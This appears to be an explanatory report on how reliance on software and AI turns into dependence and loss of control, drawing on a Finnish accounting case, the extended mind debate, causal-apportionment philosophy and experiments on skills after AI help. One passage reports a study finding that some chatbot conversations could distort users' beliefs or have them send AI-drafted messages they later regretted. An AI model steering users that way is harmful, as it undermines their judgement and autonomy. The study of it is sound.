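# Why people and societies come to depend on digital and AI systems: technology, institutions and incentives

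## What dependence on digital and AI systems means, and why its source is disputed

People and organisations depend on a digital or AI system when doing without it has become very hard or impossible. The system may be an accounting package, a satellite navigation device or a chatbot that runs on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce fluent answers. Philosophers, psychologists and researchers in information systems and AI safety disagree about how much harm this dependence does and where it comes from. Some trace it to the technology itself, which does a job so well that people stop doing it. Others blame habit, managers, the law, or the companies that sell the systems. The dispute matters most to those who fear gradual disempowerment, the hypothesised slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation.

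AI is already very widely used. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 count of more than 800 million weekly users for the chatbot ChatGPT alone, about a tenth of the world's population, and use has grown since. Such counts measure reach but are weak evidence of dependence, because they include people who ask a chatbot for just one recipe a week.

### From first use to dependence in one accounting office

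Around 2005, a Finnish accounting firm with almost 1,000 employees began using a program for fixed assets, the long-lived equipment and property whose value a business writes down each year. This work is awkward in Finland because a company may record depreciation in its accounts but hold it back in its tax return, and someone then has to reconcile the two sets of figures. An accountant typed in the details of an asset, and the program computed both sets of figures, reconciled them out of the accountant's sight and filled in the tax forms.

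In *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018) interviewed the staff about what followed. Everyone trusted the program, with good reason, since neither the auditors nor the tax office complained about its reports. The accountants rarely opened the help pages that explained its logic. They still went to seminars on new tax rules but got little from them, because the vendor would build the changes into the software anyway. One accountant who used to do the calculations by hand gradually forgot how, and a colleague who came to the task later had never learned.

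In 2015 management replaced the program and the firm's general accounting system with a single, more generic package. The accountants submitted requests for it, but they could not ask for functions they did not know existed. The new package lacked the function that allocated depreciation differences to the assets, which people on the project had mistaken for a "luxury feature". Months later the balance sheet figures no longer matched, and the staff discovered that two years of allocations were missing. They rebuilt the old program's tax form in a spreadsheet, checked new calculations against old records, wrote manuals, took courses at the chamber of commerce and bought advice from the old program's vendor. One accountant, who had handled fixed assets on the side, now spent most of her time on them.

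Only three interviewees had worked with both systems, and all three worked for the same company, so the study can show how this happens but not how often.

### Five terms that everyday speech runs together

Delegation means handing a task or decision to a system, as when a manager has a chatbot draft one letter. It need not lead to reliance or dependence. Reliance means using a system for a task one could still do without it at an acceptable level of difficulty or expense, as when a driver follows spoken directions along a road she knows. Dependence begins when doing without the system becomes very difficult or expensive, or when no alternative remains. It can occur even if nobody has lost a skill. A bank that screens ten million payments a day for fraud by machine may employ excellent investigators and still have no way to check that many payments by hand.

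Deskilling is losing a skill, or never acquiring it, because a system does the work that would have exercised it. The two Finnish accountants illustrate these two cases. Much deskilling creates no dependence, because the task has become pointless. Penttinen argues in *Technology-induced erosion of skills* that organisations must let obsolete skills go if they want the benefits of automation, and that the problem arises when workers remain accountable for a task they no longer understand. The accountants were in that position. An accountant can be legally responsible for a tax report, and in extreme cases misconduct can lead to prison.

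Loss of control means no longer being able in practice to direct, correct or withdraw a delegated decision, whatever one's formal rights. A trading firm whose program sells shares faster than anyone can intervene has lost control of those sales, even if it could return to human traders within days and so does not depend on the program. Dependence without loss of control is also common. A company may be unable to pay its staff without its payroll software but still set all the software's rules and correct any payslip.

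Published work uses these words in other ways, which makes findings hard to compare. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026), a study of software engineers, applies "dependence" to functional, repeated use that may reduce independent thinking over time, much of which would count as reliance in this report. The young adults in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) described habitual use, loss of ability and confidence, and distress when the chatbot was unavailable, which is closer to the stricter sense of dependence. One participant could not start projects without first brainstorming with AI.

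*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "overreliance", which is trusting a system beyond its capabilities, for example by accepting a wrong answer, from "overdependence", a lasting pattern of putting the system's processes in place of one's own judgement and learning. Either can occur without the other. The paper mentions lawyers who filed a court brief with six invented case citations. They over-relied on a chatbot that day but may never have needed it. Someone who lets a chatbot settle every question and happens to get sound answers has not accepted a wrong answer, but may still be unable to stop using it.

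### A test of dependence and a test of control

One can test whether a person or organisation depends on a system by asking how difficult or expensive it would be to do without it from next month, and how long the adjustment would take. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) describes a similar test for firms. The firm lists every AI component behind each of its important services and considers whether the service could fall back on an alternative, such as a manual process or a fixed set of rules, within the disruption it can tolerate. The component is "degradable" if the service could do this, and "irreducible" if the service would fail without the component. The list is often incomplete because AI tends to arrive inside a purchased product or through a delivery team that doesn't record it.

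The Finnish firm falls between the two categories. It kept going without its program, but it needed well over a year, extra labour and outside help, and its accounts were wrong in the meantime. The case also shows a weakness of the test. If someone had asked the accountants the question in 2014, they would probably have given a reassuring answer, because neither they nor their managers knew what the program was doing. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) reports that both workers and managers can fail to acknowledge skill erosion. A drill in which people work for a while with the system switched off is therefore much more reliable than an estimate.

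People who delegate a decision keep control of it only if they can take it back in practice. A right to cancel is of little use to an agency that has dismissed everyone who could do the work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes a similar distinction at the scale of a civilisation. It argues that delegation does not by itself amount to disempowerment, since people may keep effective decision rights, alternatives they can switch to, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

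Most writing on AI and loss of control is about whether humans can constrain what an AI does. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from what people want to be able to do. It defines someone as in control if they can set goals that are plausibly attainable and not bound to come about anyway, and can achieve them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens regardless, or a lottery win, because no one can reliably bring one about without cheating.

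A person or group needs four things to have control. It must be able to set and revise its goals. It needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. It needs enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way, which is called requisite variety in cybernetics. And the goals of its parts must agree sufficiently with the goals of the whole. If any of these fails, control suffers, even if no AI gains control. A court overwhelmed by fabricated evidence has lost some of its ability to reach sound judgments, even though no machine has replaced the judge. In the Finnish office, sensing failed because nobody could see that the allocations were missing.

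This approach usefully covers both modest present-day systems and imagined superintelligent ones, but its breadth is a drawback. Chin and colleagues give the example of a farmer with a great harvest who cannot cook and so stays hungry. By that standard, almost any incapacity is a lack of control. The narrower sense of control, limited to decisions that somebody has delegated, is easier to apply when judging dependence. Some social theorists object that nobody controls an economy or a political system in the first place, because outsiders can only disturb such systems, not command them. Chin and colleagues reply that the alternatives these theorists recommend, such as observing how a system works and shaping its conditions, already come close to what Chin and colleagues mean by control.

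They also insist on always specifying who is in control and at what level. At the accounting firm, management withdrew the delegation simply by deciding to. The accountants, who had to do the work afterwards, did not want the program gone and had little influence over what replaced it.

### Five hard cases

Societies depend on few things more than writing, if dependence is measured only by how hard it would be to give something up. If a society gave up writing next month, its courts, hospitals and tax offices would stop, and people would need generations to build a culture of memory that could do even part of the work. Yet writers choose each word and can strike it out, and no company can withdraw the alphabet. People who object to depending on digital systems therefore cannot be objecting to dependence as such.

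The pocket calculator is an easier case. Someone without one can borrow another or work more slowly on paper, and users can check any result that looks odd. Ibrahim and colleagues explain that few people worry about losing mental arithmetic because calculators are highly reliable, the skill has clear limits, and errors usually do little harm. They doubt that the same reasoning applies to language models, which are not yet reliably correct and which take over writing, critical reasoning and judgement. People also need these abilities to notice that an answer is wrong.

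How serious it is to depend on satellite navigation varies with the user. A driver who lost it would spend some weeks using maps and taking wrong turns, and while she has it she can ignore any instruction. A delivery company that hires drivers with no local knowledge would face much more disruption. Neither can keep the satellites running. Sharma and colleagues argue that deskilling need not disempower anyone, since a sailor who can no longer steer by the stars but has GPS still knows where he is and still goes where he wants, but this holds only while the GPS signal is available.

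Airline pilots have the right to take back control from the autopilot and can disconnect it in a moment. But they can exercise that right effectively only if they can still fly the aircraft by hand and know what it was doing when they took over. Two airlines with identical aircraft could therefore get different results from the test of control, depending on how much manual flying each requires of its crews.

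The AI adviser on personal decisions is the hardest case, because a user needs judgment to decide to stop, and she has been leaving that judgment to the adviser. This is so even though users appear to lose nothing by going without it next month, since they can close the window and consult friends or decide for themselves. Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude, an assistant made by Anthropic, where the two lead authors work. They found that some users requested word-for-word romantic messages over 50 to 100 exchanges or more, and others sought permission for everyday choices. Some sent what the AI had drafted and later regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

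These researchers call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not truly her own, or her actions go against her values. Neither deference nor lost skill is enough by itself. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious potential to distort the user's picture of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, though rates were much higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. The study mostly measures the potential for harm, because a transcript seldom shows what the user did next, and it cannot show whether the user could have decided unaided. User approval does not show that a conversation was harmless either, since users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. Both tests therefore give an unclear result for this kind of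 product, and a clearer result would require following people over months.

### Whether a reliable aid is part of the mind

Writing and the calculator suggest a more radical reply to the whole worry. Perhaps a person who thinks with a dependable aid is simply thinking, and the aid is part of her mind. *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) makes the best-known case for this view.

Clark and Chalmers begin with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape by 90 degrees in the head takes about 1,000 milliseconds. Turning it on the screen takes about 100, plus about 200 to select the button, and players use the button partly to find out whether a shape will fit. If a player had a brain implant that turned shapes as fast as the computer, most people would count the implant's work as part of her thinking. The button does the same work, and excluding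 it only because it is outside the skull would assume the point in dispute. Clark and Chalmers conclude that a process outside the head is cognitive if it would count as cognitive inside the head.

The argument then moves from processing to belief. Inga wants to see an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he carries everywhere and walks there too. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga. The philosopher Brie Gertler also divides the argument into these two parts and regards the claim about beliefs as the more contentious.

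Clark and Chalmers do not count every aid as part of the mind. Otto's notebook has four features that qualify it: he consults it whenever it is relevant, can easily get at its contents, accepts at once what he reads there, and made the entries because he had earlier judged them true. Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether the last feature is necessary. They answer the objection that a notebook can go missing by noting that brains also fail, as in sleep or drunkenness, and that reliable availability is enough.

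If the argument succeeds, it answers the complaint that people who use aids are not really doing their own thinking, but it does not make losing the aid any less harmful. Clark and Chalmers observe that removing the external part lowers a person's competence just as removing part of the brain would. They add that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. On their view, a company that withdraws or alters a chatbot someone has come to think with is doing something closer to interfering with that person than to ending a subscription.

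Otto wrote his notebook himself, but a chatbot's answers are new to the user, who has never judged them true, and the company behind the chatbot can change how it answers overnight. The remaining condition, immediate acceptance, helps make the notebook part of Otto's mind. But immediately accepting answers from a system that sometimes errs is what Ibrahim and colleagues mean by overreliance. A user who checks each answer is safer but has less claim to an extended mind.

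Later work in this tradition is similarly divided. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark argues that it is basic human nature to build hybrid thinking systems, and that recognising this should change how people see AI's threats and promises. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition*, place generative AI somewhere between an external aid and a person's own intention, because it supplies part of what the user goes on to mean. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, accept that AI can become part of the self but warn that reclaiming independent judgement may become prohibitively difficult. They attribute this risk to unstructured delegation, in which nobody has settled which judgements stay with the human, and do not regard lost skill as a danger in itself.

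### The candidates for a cause

Delegation can be blamed on many things, and all the main ones were present in the Finnish office. Technology here means what a system can do and how it does it, regardless of who sells it. The office's program was accurate and worked out of sight. An incentive is a reward or penalty that makes one choice more attractive than another, and the accounting manager described margins so thin that automation was the right choice. Habit means what people do repeatedly without deciding each time, such as leaving the help pages unopened. Organisational choices are decisions about purchasing, staffing and training, including the decision to drop the program and the failure to insist that anyone understand it. Regulation means binding public rules and their enforcement. Finnish tax law made the task complicated enough to create a market for the program.

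Each possible cause of dependence can support a rival explanation. Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, puts technology first, arguing that once AI makes better decisions than people do, even an AI that serves their interests will erode their autonomy, because deciding for themselves will only bring worse results. Those who put commerce first reply that companies profit from users who cannot leave and design their products to keep them. A third group holds that convenience and the example of others are enough to create dependence, even if no one designs for it. Researchers who study organisations point to managers who cut the staff and training needed to keep an alternative available. Lawyers may point to rules that require automated processing or let it spread unchecked. Other writers think that no single cause is primary and expect each to strengthen the rest.

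These answers overlap. Krook assumes that institutions will come to prefer machine decisions and resist human ones, so even he does not attribute dependence to capability alone. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 272 specialists, reports a similar spread of views. One expert wanted to hold AI developers primarily responsible for lost autonomy, because their design choices determine how much of it people keep. Another feared the influence that two dominant companies would gain as people handed their decisions to the same tools.

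Even people close to a single case disagree. The accounting manager thought complacency had caught his team off guard. Rinta-Kahila (2024), one of the researchers who studied the firm, points to annual and quarterly targets, which lead organisations to favour whatever helps in the short term. Both can be right, since complacency describes how the staff behaved and the targets explain why nobody paid to prevent it. The 2018 study proposes comparing similar firms that kept and dropped the same software. That would reveal more about the effects of losing a system than about why people came to need it. To separate the causes, researchers would have to find firms that used the same program under different margins, training rules or tax laws.

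## What it means to call one cause the main one

Even if researchers compared firms that used the same program under different conditions, they would still have to decide what the findings implied about the main cause. People who ask whether dependence comes mainly from the technology may be asking any of four questions, and each can have a different answer in the same case. They may want to know what the dependence could not have arisen without, why it is worse in one place than in another, what someone could change to reduce it most, or who should be held responsible for it.

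The accountants in the Finnish office would not have forgotten how to reconcile depreciation if they had kept doing it by hand, so the program was a necessary cause. The tax law was also necessary, because without it there would have been little to forget. A rival firm might have bought the same program, had its accountants work through a few assets by hand every year, and later changed its software without much trouble. Since both firms would have had the program, it could not explain why only one suffered, but the yearly practice could. Yet the most useful change the Finnish firm could have made in 2015 was probably to list everything the old program did before replacing it, which would have cost the firm very little.

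Responsibility depends on people's duties and what they knew, as well as on causation. The managers chose the new package and decided how much training to pay for. The accountants were legally responsible for the tax reports. The vendor sold a program that worked. Nobody can hold the program itself responsible, even if it was a necessary cause.

### An invented example

Suppose someone could score an organisation's dependence from 0 to 100, and only two things affected the score. One is whether capable technology is available. The other is whether incentives are strong, as when a vendor profits from customers who cannot leave and managers earn bonuses for cutting this quarter's costs.

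| Dependence score | Weak incentives | Strong incentives |
|---|---|---|
| No capable technology | 10 | 15 |
| Capable technology | 20 | 70 |

Technology alone raises the dependence score by 10 and incentives alone raise it by 5, but together they raise it by 60, which is 45 more than the sum of their separate effects. Whether technology is necessary therefore depends on the level of dependence in question. Incentives can raise the score a little without technology, but no organisation scores above 20 unless it has both.

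Measuring each cause by removing it does not show how to divide the 60-point rise between the technology and the incentives. Without the technology, the score in the full case falls from 70 to 15, a drop of 55. Without the incentives, it falls from 70 to 20, a drop of 50. The drops add up to 105 because both include the same 45 points. It is therefore true both that 92 per cent of the rise would vanish without the technology and that 83 per cent would vanish without the incentives. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About Causal Inference*, a guide for researchers who run experiments on politics and government, describes causes in general as "non-rival", meaning that giving credit to one does not reduce the credit available to another.

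Some people still want shares that add up to the total. The best-known method is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1951 for dividing the gains of a joint venture among its members. Each cause's share is the average of what it adds across every possible order of introducing the causes. If technology comes first, it adds 10 and incentives then add 50. If incentives come first, they add 5 and technology then adds 55. The averages are 32.5 for technology and 27.5 for incentives, which add up to 60.

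This method credits each cause with the effect it has alone plus half of the joint 45 points. It is the only method that meets four conditions of fair division, among them that the shares add up to the whole and that equal contributors get equal shares. These conditions are sensible for business partners, who have claims on the proceeds, but technology and incentives have no such claims, and no fact about the organisation makes half of the joint effect belong to the technology. The shares also do not predict what any change would do. A government that abolished the technology in the full case would lower the score by 55, and one that introduced it where incentives were weak would raise the score by 10. The technology's share of 32.5 is only the average of those two effects, so it would be a good forecast for someone who thought strong and weak incentives equally likely.

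The shares also depend on how one groups the causes. Suppose "incentives" is split into two causes, the vendor's profits from locked-in customers and the managers' bonuses, and neither has any effect without the other. There are now three causes and six orders in which to add them. Technology adds 10 in the four orders where it does not come last and 55 in the two where it does, so its share falls to 25. The two incentives get 17.5 each, or 35 together. Incentives now have a larger share than technology, although no score in the table has changed. When someone cites such shares to show that one cause is the main one, the result depends partly on how they chose to list the causes.

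### Why differences between countries can mislead

Most real evidence comes from places that differ, and researchers tend to ask how much of the difference each cause accounts for. The geneticist Richard Lewontin argued in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974) that this method answers a different question from the one people care about. He was writing in a dispute over whether people owe their intelligence test scores to their genes or to their surroundings.

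He began with two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, one can count how many each has laid. But when one man prepares the mortar and his partner does all the laying, comparing litres of mortar with litres of brick reveals nothing about who contributed more. Genes and environment are related in the second way, since every organism results from both. Scientists who saw this stopped trying to divide up a person's height. They asked instead how much of the variation in height across a population went with differences in genes, and how much with differences in environment. The statistical method for this is the analysis of variance. It breaks down each individual's distance from the population average as follows:

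Y − m = (G − m) + (E − m) + GE + e

Here Y is the individual's measurement and m is the average for the whole population. G is the average for everyone with the same genes, and E is the average for everyone in the same environment. GE is whatever the particular combination adds beyond those two, and e is whatever remains, such as measurement error. Every term is, or depends on, an average over the particular population studied. Lewontin concluded that the result describes that population at that time and does not in general show what genes or environments do.

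The invented scores can illustrate this, with technology in place of genes and each country's institutions, which create weak or strong incentives, in place of the environment. If equal numbers of countries fall into the four boxes of the table, technology accounts for about 46 per cent of the variance in dependence, incentives for about 33 per cent, and their interaction for the rest. If the technology then spreads to 95 per cent of countries, while half of all countries still have strong incentives, technology's share falls to about 8 per cent and that of incentives rises to about 88 per cent. Once every country has the technology, its share is zero. A researcher would then credit all differences between countries to their institutions, even though no country could have scored 70 without the technology. The effects of technology and incentives stay the same throughout, and only the number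 of countries with the technology changes.

When the same few chatbots and office packages are sold almost everywhere, comparing countries probably cannot reveal much about how the software contributes to dependence. Even if such a comparison correctly found that institutions explain most of the variation in dependence, that would not be evidence that the technology was harmless.

Lewontin also showed that removing one source of variation can increase the total, though people tend to assume it must reduce it. The invented scores are an example. With equal numbers of countries in the four boxes, the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is about 580. If every country then gets the technology, countries no longer differ in it, but half of them score 20 and half score 70, so the variance rises to 625.

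A cause that accounts for a large share of the variance may still be easy to counteract. Lewontin pointed out that a simple change in environment may completely alter a trait even when the differences in that trait within a population are entirely genetic. Doctors can treat inherited disorders of metabolism, for example. Similarly, if technology accounted for nearly all the differences in dependence between firms, a new training rule might still remove most of the dependence.

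Lewontin thought researchers need to know the outcome for each combination of causes. Geneticists call this the norm of reaction, and the table of four scores is a very small one. The analysis of variance can replace it only when effects add together, so that strong incentives would raise dependence by the same amount with or without capable technology. Lewontin complained that people often assume this because it is convenient, although the assumption had often proved false when geneticists checked it. In one set of experiments on fruit flies, the strain whose larvae survived best at one temperature was frequently not the best at another.

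Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, objects that Lewontin's examples blur the difference between an effect and a measurable factor, and so obscure how hard it is to get from observing that a trait varies between locations to finding what about those locations makes it vary. His objection adds to Lewontin's warning more than it weakens it. For example, a study might find that Danish and Italian offices depend on the same payroll program to very different degrees. "Country" would then explain the variation, but the researcher would still have to find out whether labour law, firm size, training or something else caused the difference.

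### Which cause made the difference

Physicists can sometimes divide an effect between its causes. Sober (1988), in *Apportioning causal responsibility*, notes that in classical physics it makes sense to ask whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. One law gives the gravitational force, another gives the electrical force, and the two forces add. No such rule divides a plant's height between its genes and its environment, because neither contributes anything without the other. Sober concluded that science has no single way of apportioning causal responsibility, and that each science has its own understanding of the problem. Dependence on software seems much more like a plant's height than a particle's acceleration in this respect.

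Sober also discusses a case in which a cause makes no difference. Sherlock Holmes shoots Moriarty dead, but if he had not fired, Watson would have, and Moriarty would have died anyway. AI companies are sometimes in a similar position, since a customer that one company turns away can often buy a comparable product from another. Very little may change if one company withdraws. The company may still bear responsibility for what its product does, just as Holmes's shot is still his own act even though Watson would have fired. The fact that another company would have sold the product is therefore a better reason not to rely on one company's restraint than to excuse the company that sold it.

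Lawyers face a similar problem when several parties contribute to one harm. Strassfeld's *Causal Comparisons* examines whether courts could apportion legal responsibility by comparing causes, and finds that "A was a more important cause than B" has several meanings. A court would first have to decide what it meant by the phrase, and Strassfeld's own answer combines two of the meanings. Even then, the comparison would not establish what each party had promised, what it could have foreseen or whom it had a duty to protect. In the invented example, removing the technology lowers the score slightly more than removing the incentives does, but this does not show that the engineers are slightly more to blame than the sales directors.

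The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill doubted that people had any reason beyond their own interests to call one factor the cause and the rest background. Waters (2007), in *Causes that Make a Difference*, replies that there is often an objective reason. Many things in a cell are as necessary to a trait as the genes are, but only some of them vary in a given population. In classic experiments on fruit flies, many factors could have altered the flies' eye colour, but only one gene actually differed from fly to fly, and it accounted for all the differences in colour. Waters calls such a factor an actual difference maker, and the others only potential ones. He regards this distinction as a fact about the flies, not about the scientist's interests.

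By this standard, software that every country uses in the same form is only a potential difference maker, and the institutions that vary are the actual ones. In *Is Actual Difference Making Actually Different?* (2009), the philosopher Robert Northcott accepts this distinction but denies that it makes the choice of cause independent of human interests. He points out that a missing protein would also have changed the flies' eye colour. The protein is only a potential difference maker because every fly in the experiment had it, so the choice of population partly determines which causes count as actual.

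Northcott's objection seems right, and it may explain much of the dispute over dependence. Someone who compares countries or firms in the same year will find that institutions make the difference, because the technology hardly varies. Someone who compares one country before and after chatbots arrived will give the technology much more weight, because many of the country's institutions have barely changed. Krook's case for putting technology first rests on what happens as AI improves, which is a comparison over time. A critic who answers him by pointing to a well-run firm that uses AI without becoming dependent is comparing firms, so both may be correct.

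Other philosophers look for features that make some causes more worth singling out. *Causal selection in context* (2025) lists several proposals, including stability and specificity. A specific cause works more like a dial than a switch, because different settings produce different amounts or kinds of the effect. Specificity is a good reason to leave the electricity supply out of an account of why people depend on chatbots, even though no one could use a chatbot without it. But specificity does not help to choose between technology and incentives, because both vary by degree, as when a system is more or less capable or a bonus is larger or smaller.

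### Is the question meaningless?

This may mean that nobody should ask which cause is the main one. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, reports a professional consensus among biologists that it is meaningless to say how much genes or environment contribute to a single organism. If technology and incentives are as entangled as genes and environment, asking which one produces dependence seems just as meaningless.

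Northcott's reply is that one can always ask how much of an effect there would have been under some definite alternative. He defines the strength of a cause C as:

E(C & W) − E(C₀ & W₀)

E is the amount of the effect. C₀ is the alternative to C, which may be its absence or a different level of it. W and W₀ are the background conditions, which one keeps as constant as possible. The answer depends on the alternative and the background, but once both are specified, it is a matter of fact. In the invented example, moving from weak to strong incentives raises dependence by 50 points where capable technology is present and by 5 where it is absent, and both figures are correct for their respective backgrounds.

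He illustrates this with an imaginary corn plant 145 centimetres tall, grown from the most expensive of three strains with the best of three fertilisers. Without genes there would be no plant, so the genes contribute 145 centimetres. There would also be no plant in an environment where nothing can grow, so the environment contributes 145 as well, and so do the two together. Contributions measured this way need not add up. The results are very different when the comparison is with the other products on sale. The best fertiliser added 45 centimetres over the average of the other two, while the best strain added only 7.5 over the average of the other two.

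The farmer who wants taller corn next year needs to know how much of each improvement her money can buy. She now uses each strain and each fertiliser on a third of her plants. If the same money would either raise the best strain's share to two thirds, adding 2.5 centimetres to the average height, or raise the best fertiliser's share to a half, adding 7.5, she should buy fertiliser. But if it would either put the best strain everywhere, adding 5 centimetres, or raise the best fertiliser's share to only 40 per cent, adding 3, she should buy seed, even though the biology of corn is the same in both cases.

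Policy on dependence is similar. Dependence falls most in the invented table when the technology is removed, but no government can erase the knowledge of how to build language models, and a ban would also sacrifice whatever good they do. The realistic options are usually partial, such as a limit on contracts that lock customers in or a requirement to keep some staff trained. Nobody can predict the effect of a partial measure from a table with only "weak" and "strong" in it, so someone would have to try one and measure the result.

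Northcott's formula leaves hard choices to the person who uses it. If an office would otherwise use older software, it is not obvious what counts as the absence of AI, and the older software may already have created much of the dependence. It is also hard to keep the background constant. If companies could not profit from customers who depend on them, they might build different products or fewer of them, so changing the incentives would also change the technology. Anyone using the formula therefore needs to choose the comparison carefully, but the question is still meaningful. The objection does succeed against anyone who wants a single percentage for technology's share of the blame without specifying a comparison.

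### Two comparisons that would count as evidence

The most informative studies of dependence would vary either the technology or the institutions and keep the other the same. To learn what institutions contribute, researchers can compare firms that use the same version of a payroll program but have different training rules, profit margins or legal duties. They can also compare different technologies under the same institutions to learn what technology contributes. A hospital might give some wards a system that proposes a diagnosis and others a system that only checks the doctor's diagnosis, or a school might try two designs of AI tutor, as one tutoring experiment did.

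Large and lasting differences in dependence between firms with the same program would show that dependence is not built into the software, though the software might still be necessary. If the firms ended up equally dependent, that would support technological determinism, the family of views on which technology largely fixes how society develops, but only if their rules differed substantially and they had had years to diverge. If dependence rose sharply after one hospital adopted a more capable system, with staffing and rules unchanged, that would be evidence that the technology was the main cause. It would not explain why the manufacturer had designed the system that way, which might be because of commercial incentives.

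One comparison of each kind is not enough. A researcher who started only from places with both capable technology and strong incentives, and varied one at a time, would find effects of 50 and 55 points and might conclude that either cause was powerful alone. She would also need the last box of the table, the score of 10 with neither cause, to see that each has little effect alone. Few organisations now lack capable technology, so much of that evidence has to come from historical records.

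Firms also choose their software, which makes simple comparisons unreliable. Lewontin gave the example of animals that tolerate heat poorly and seek out cooler places, so that their genes and surroundings no longer vary independently. Similarly, firms with the thinnest margins may buy the most automated systems, and a researcher could then mistake the effect of thin margins for the effect of the software. Random assignment solves this problem within a school or a hospital. For whole firms, the best substitute is a change the firm did not choose, such as a parent company imposing one system on all its subsidiaries.

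Even a good comparison is evidence only about the conditions it was made in. Lewontin described traits that hardly vary across the environments a species usually lives in but vary widely in new ones. Institutions that keep dependence low with today's AI might likewise fail with much more capable systems, and a study of today's offices could not rule that out.

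## How the technology itself can produce dependence

The case for blaming the technology needs no greedy vendor or careless manager. It goes like this:

1. When a system does a task well and with little effort, people use it.
2. People who use it practise the task less.
3. Skills that people stop practising fade, and skills that they never practise do not form.
4. So people come to depend on the system, under almost any institutions.

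The last step of the argument also requires that lost skills be hard to recover, which researchers have tested much less than the rest. Someone who has lost a skill depends on the system only if she still needs the task done and would find relearning slow or expensive. A driver who has forgotten the way to her dentist can learn it again in a week.

There is good evidence that people find a capable system hard to avoid using. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) describe pilots for an experiment on programmers. In the first, 35 per cent of participants told to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25 per cent did so despite a stricter warning. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform, where they could record participants' screens. The participants in these pilots were online workers doing a one-off job and probably cared more about finishing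 than about learning, so the results show how convenience affects people with little reason to resist it.

### The irony of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge about industrial control rooms and aircraft cockpits, is the classic account of how automation erodes the skills operators need to take over from it. Engineers automate the parts of a job they know how to specify, which are mostly routine, and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But machines tend to fail in unusual conditions, when the work is hardest. The operator then needs more skill than someone who ran the plant by hand all day, but she has less because she rarely runs it.

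Bainbridge also saw why the problem can stay hidden for years. The first people to supervise an automated plant usually learned the work by hand, but their successors have no such experience to draw on. Greater reliability makes the problem worse, because an operator whose system fails only once every five years gets almost no practice at taking over. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on operator training.

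The Finnish accounting office followed this pattern: one accountant forgot how to do the calculations, and a later colleague never learned them. On this account, people can lose the ability to do without a system even if it works properly and its maker is honest, which is a reason to put technology first among the causes of dependence. But Bainbridge's remedy was training, which an employer can choose whether to pay for, so her argument does not show that dependence develops regardless of what institutions do.

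### What people can do once the AI is gone

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 adults in the United States. In the first, everyone received 15 fraction problems. One group had a chat window with OpenAI's GPT-5 for the first 12. The researchers had given the model each problem and its solution in advance, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the right answer at once. The window then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and wrong answers carried no penalty, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

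The second experiment repeated the first with a better design, and the third used reading comprehension questions. The results on the final three problems were as follows:

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
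| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably too large. To screen out people who could not do fractions, Liu and colleagues had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This rule excluded 43 of the 163 people without AI but only 6 of the 191 with it, because weak participants could pass by copying the model's answers. In the second experiment, they tested everyone before the AI appeared, and the gap shrank to 6 points. Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores, fell from 0.45 to 0.20, which researchers conventionally call small. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. In the reading experiment, both differences were significant, with a d of 0.42 for each.

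Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that working alone feels harder. Some participants may also have been annoyed at losing the AI. The researchers tried to allow for this in the second experiment by giving the other group a panel that vanished too, but it only held solutions they had already seen, so few people would have minded losing it. The lower scores are easier to explain, because people without AI had worked through 11 or 12 problems by the time of the test and many of those with AI had not. Most of them probably missed some practice rather than lost a skill they already had.

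Shen and Tamkin studied 52 programmers learning to use Trio, a code library new to all of them. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks, and half could use an assistant running on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the AI group scored 50 per cent on average and the others 67 per cent, an effect size (d) of 0.74. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster, because some spent up to 11 minutes composing questions.

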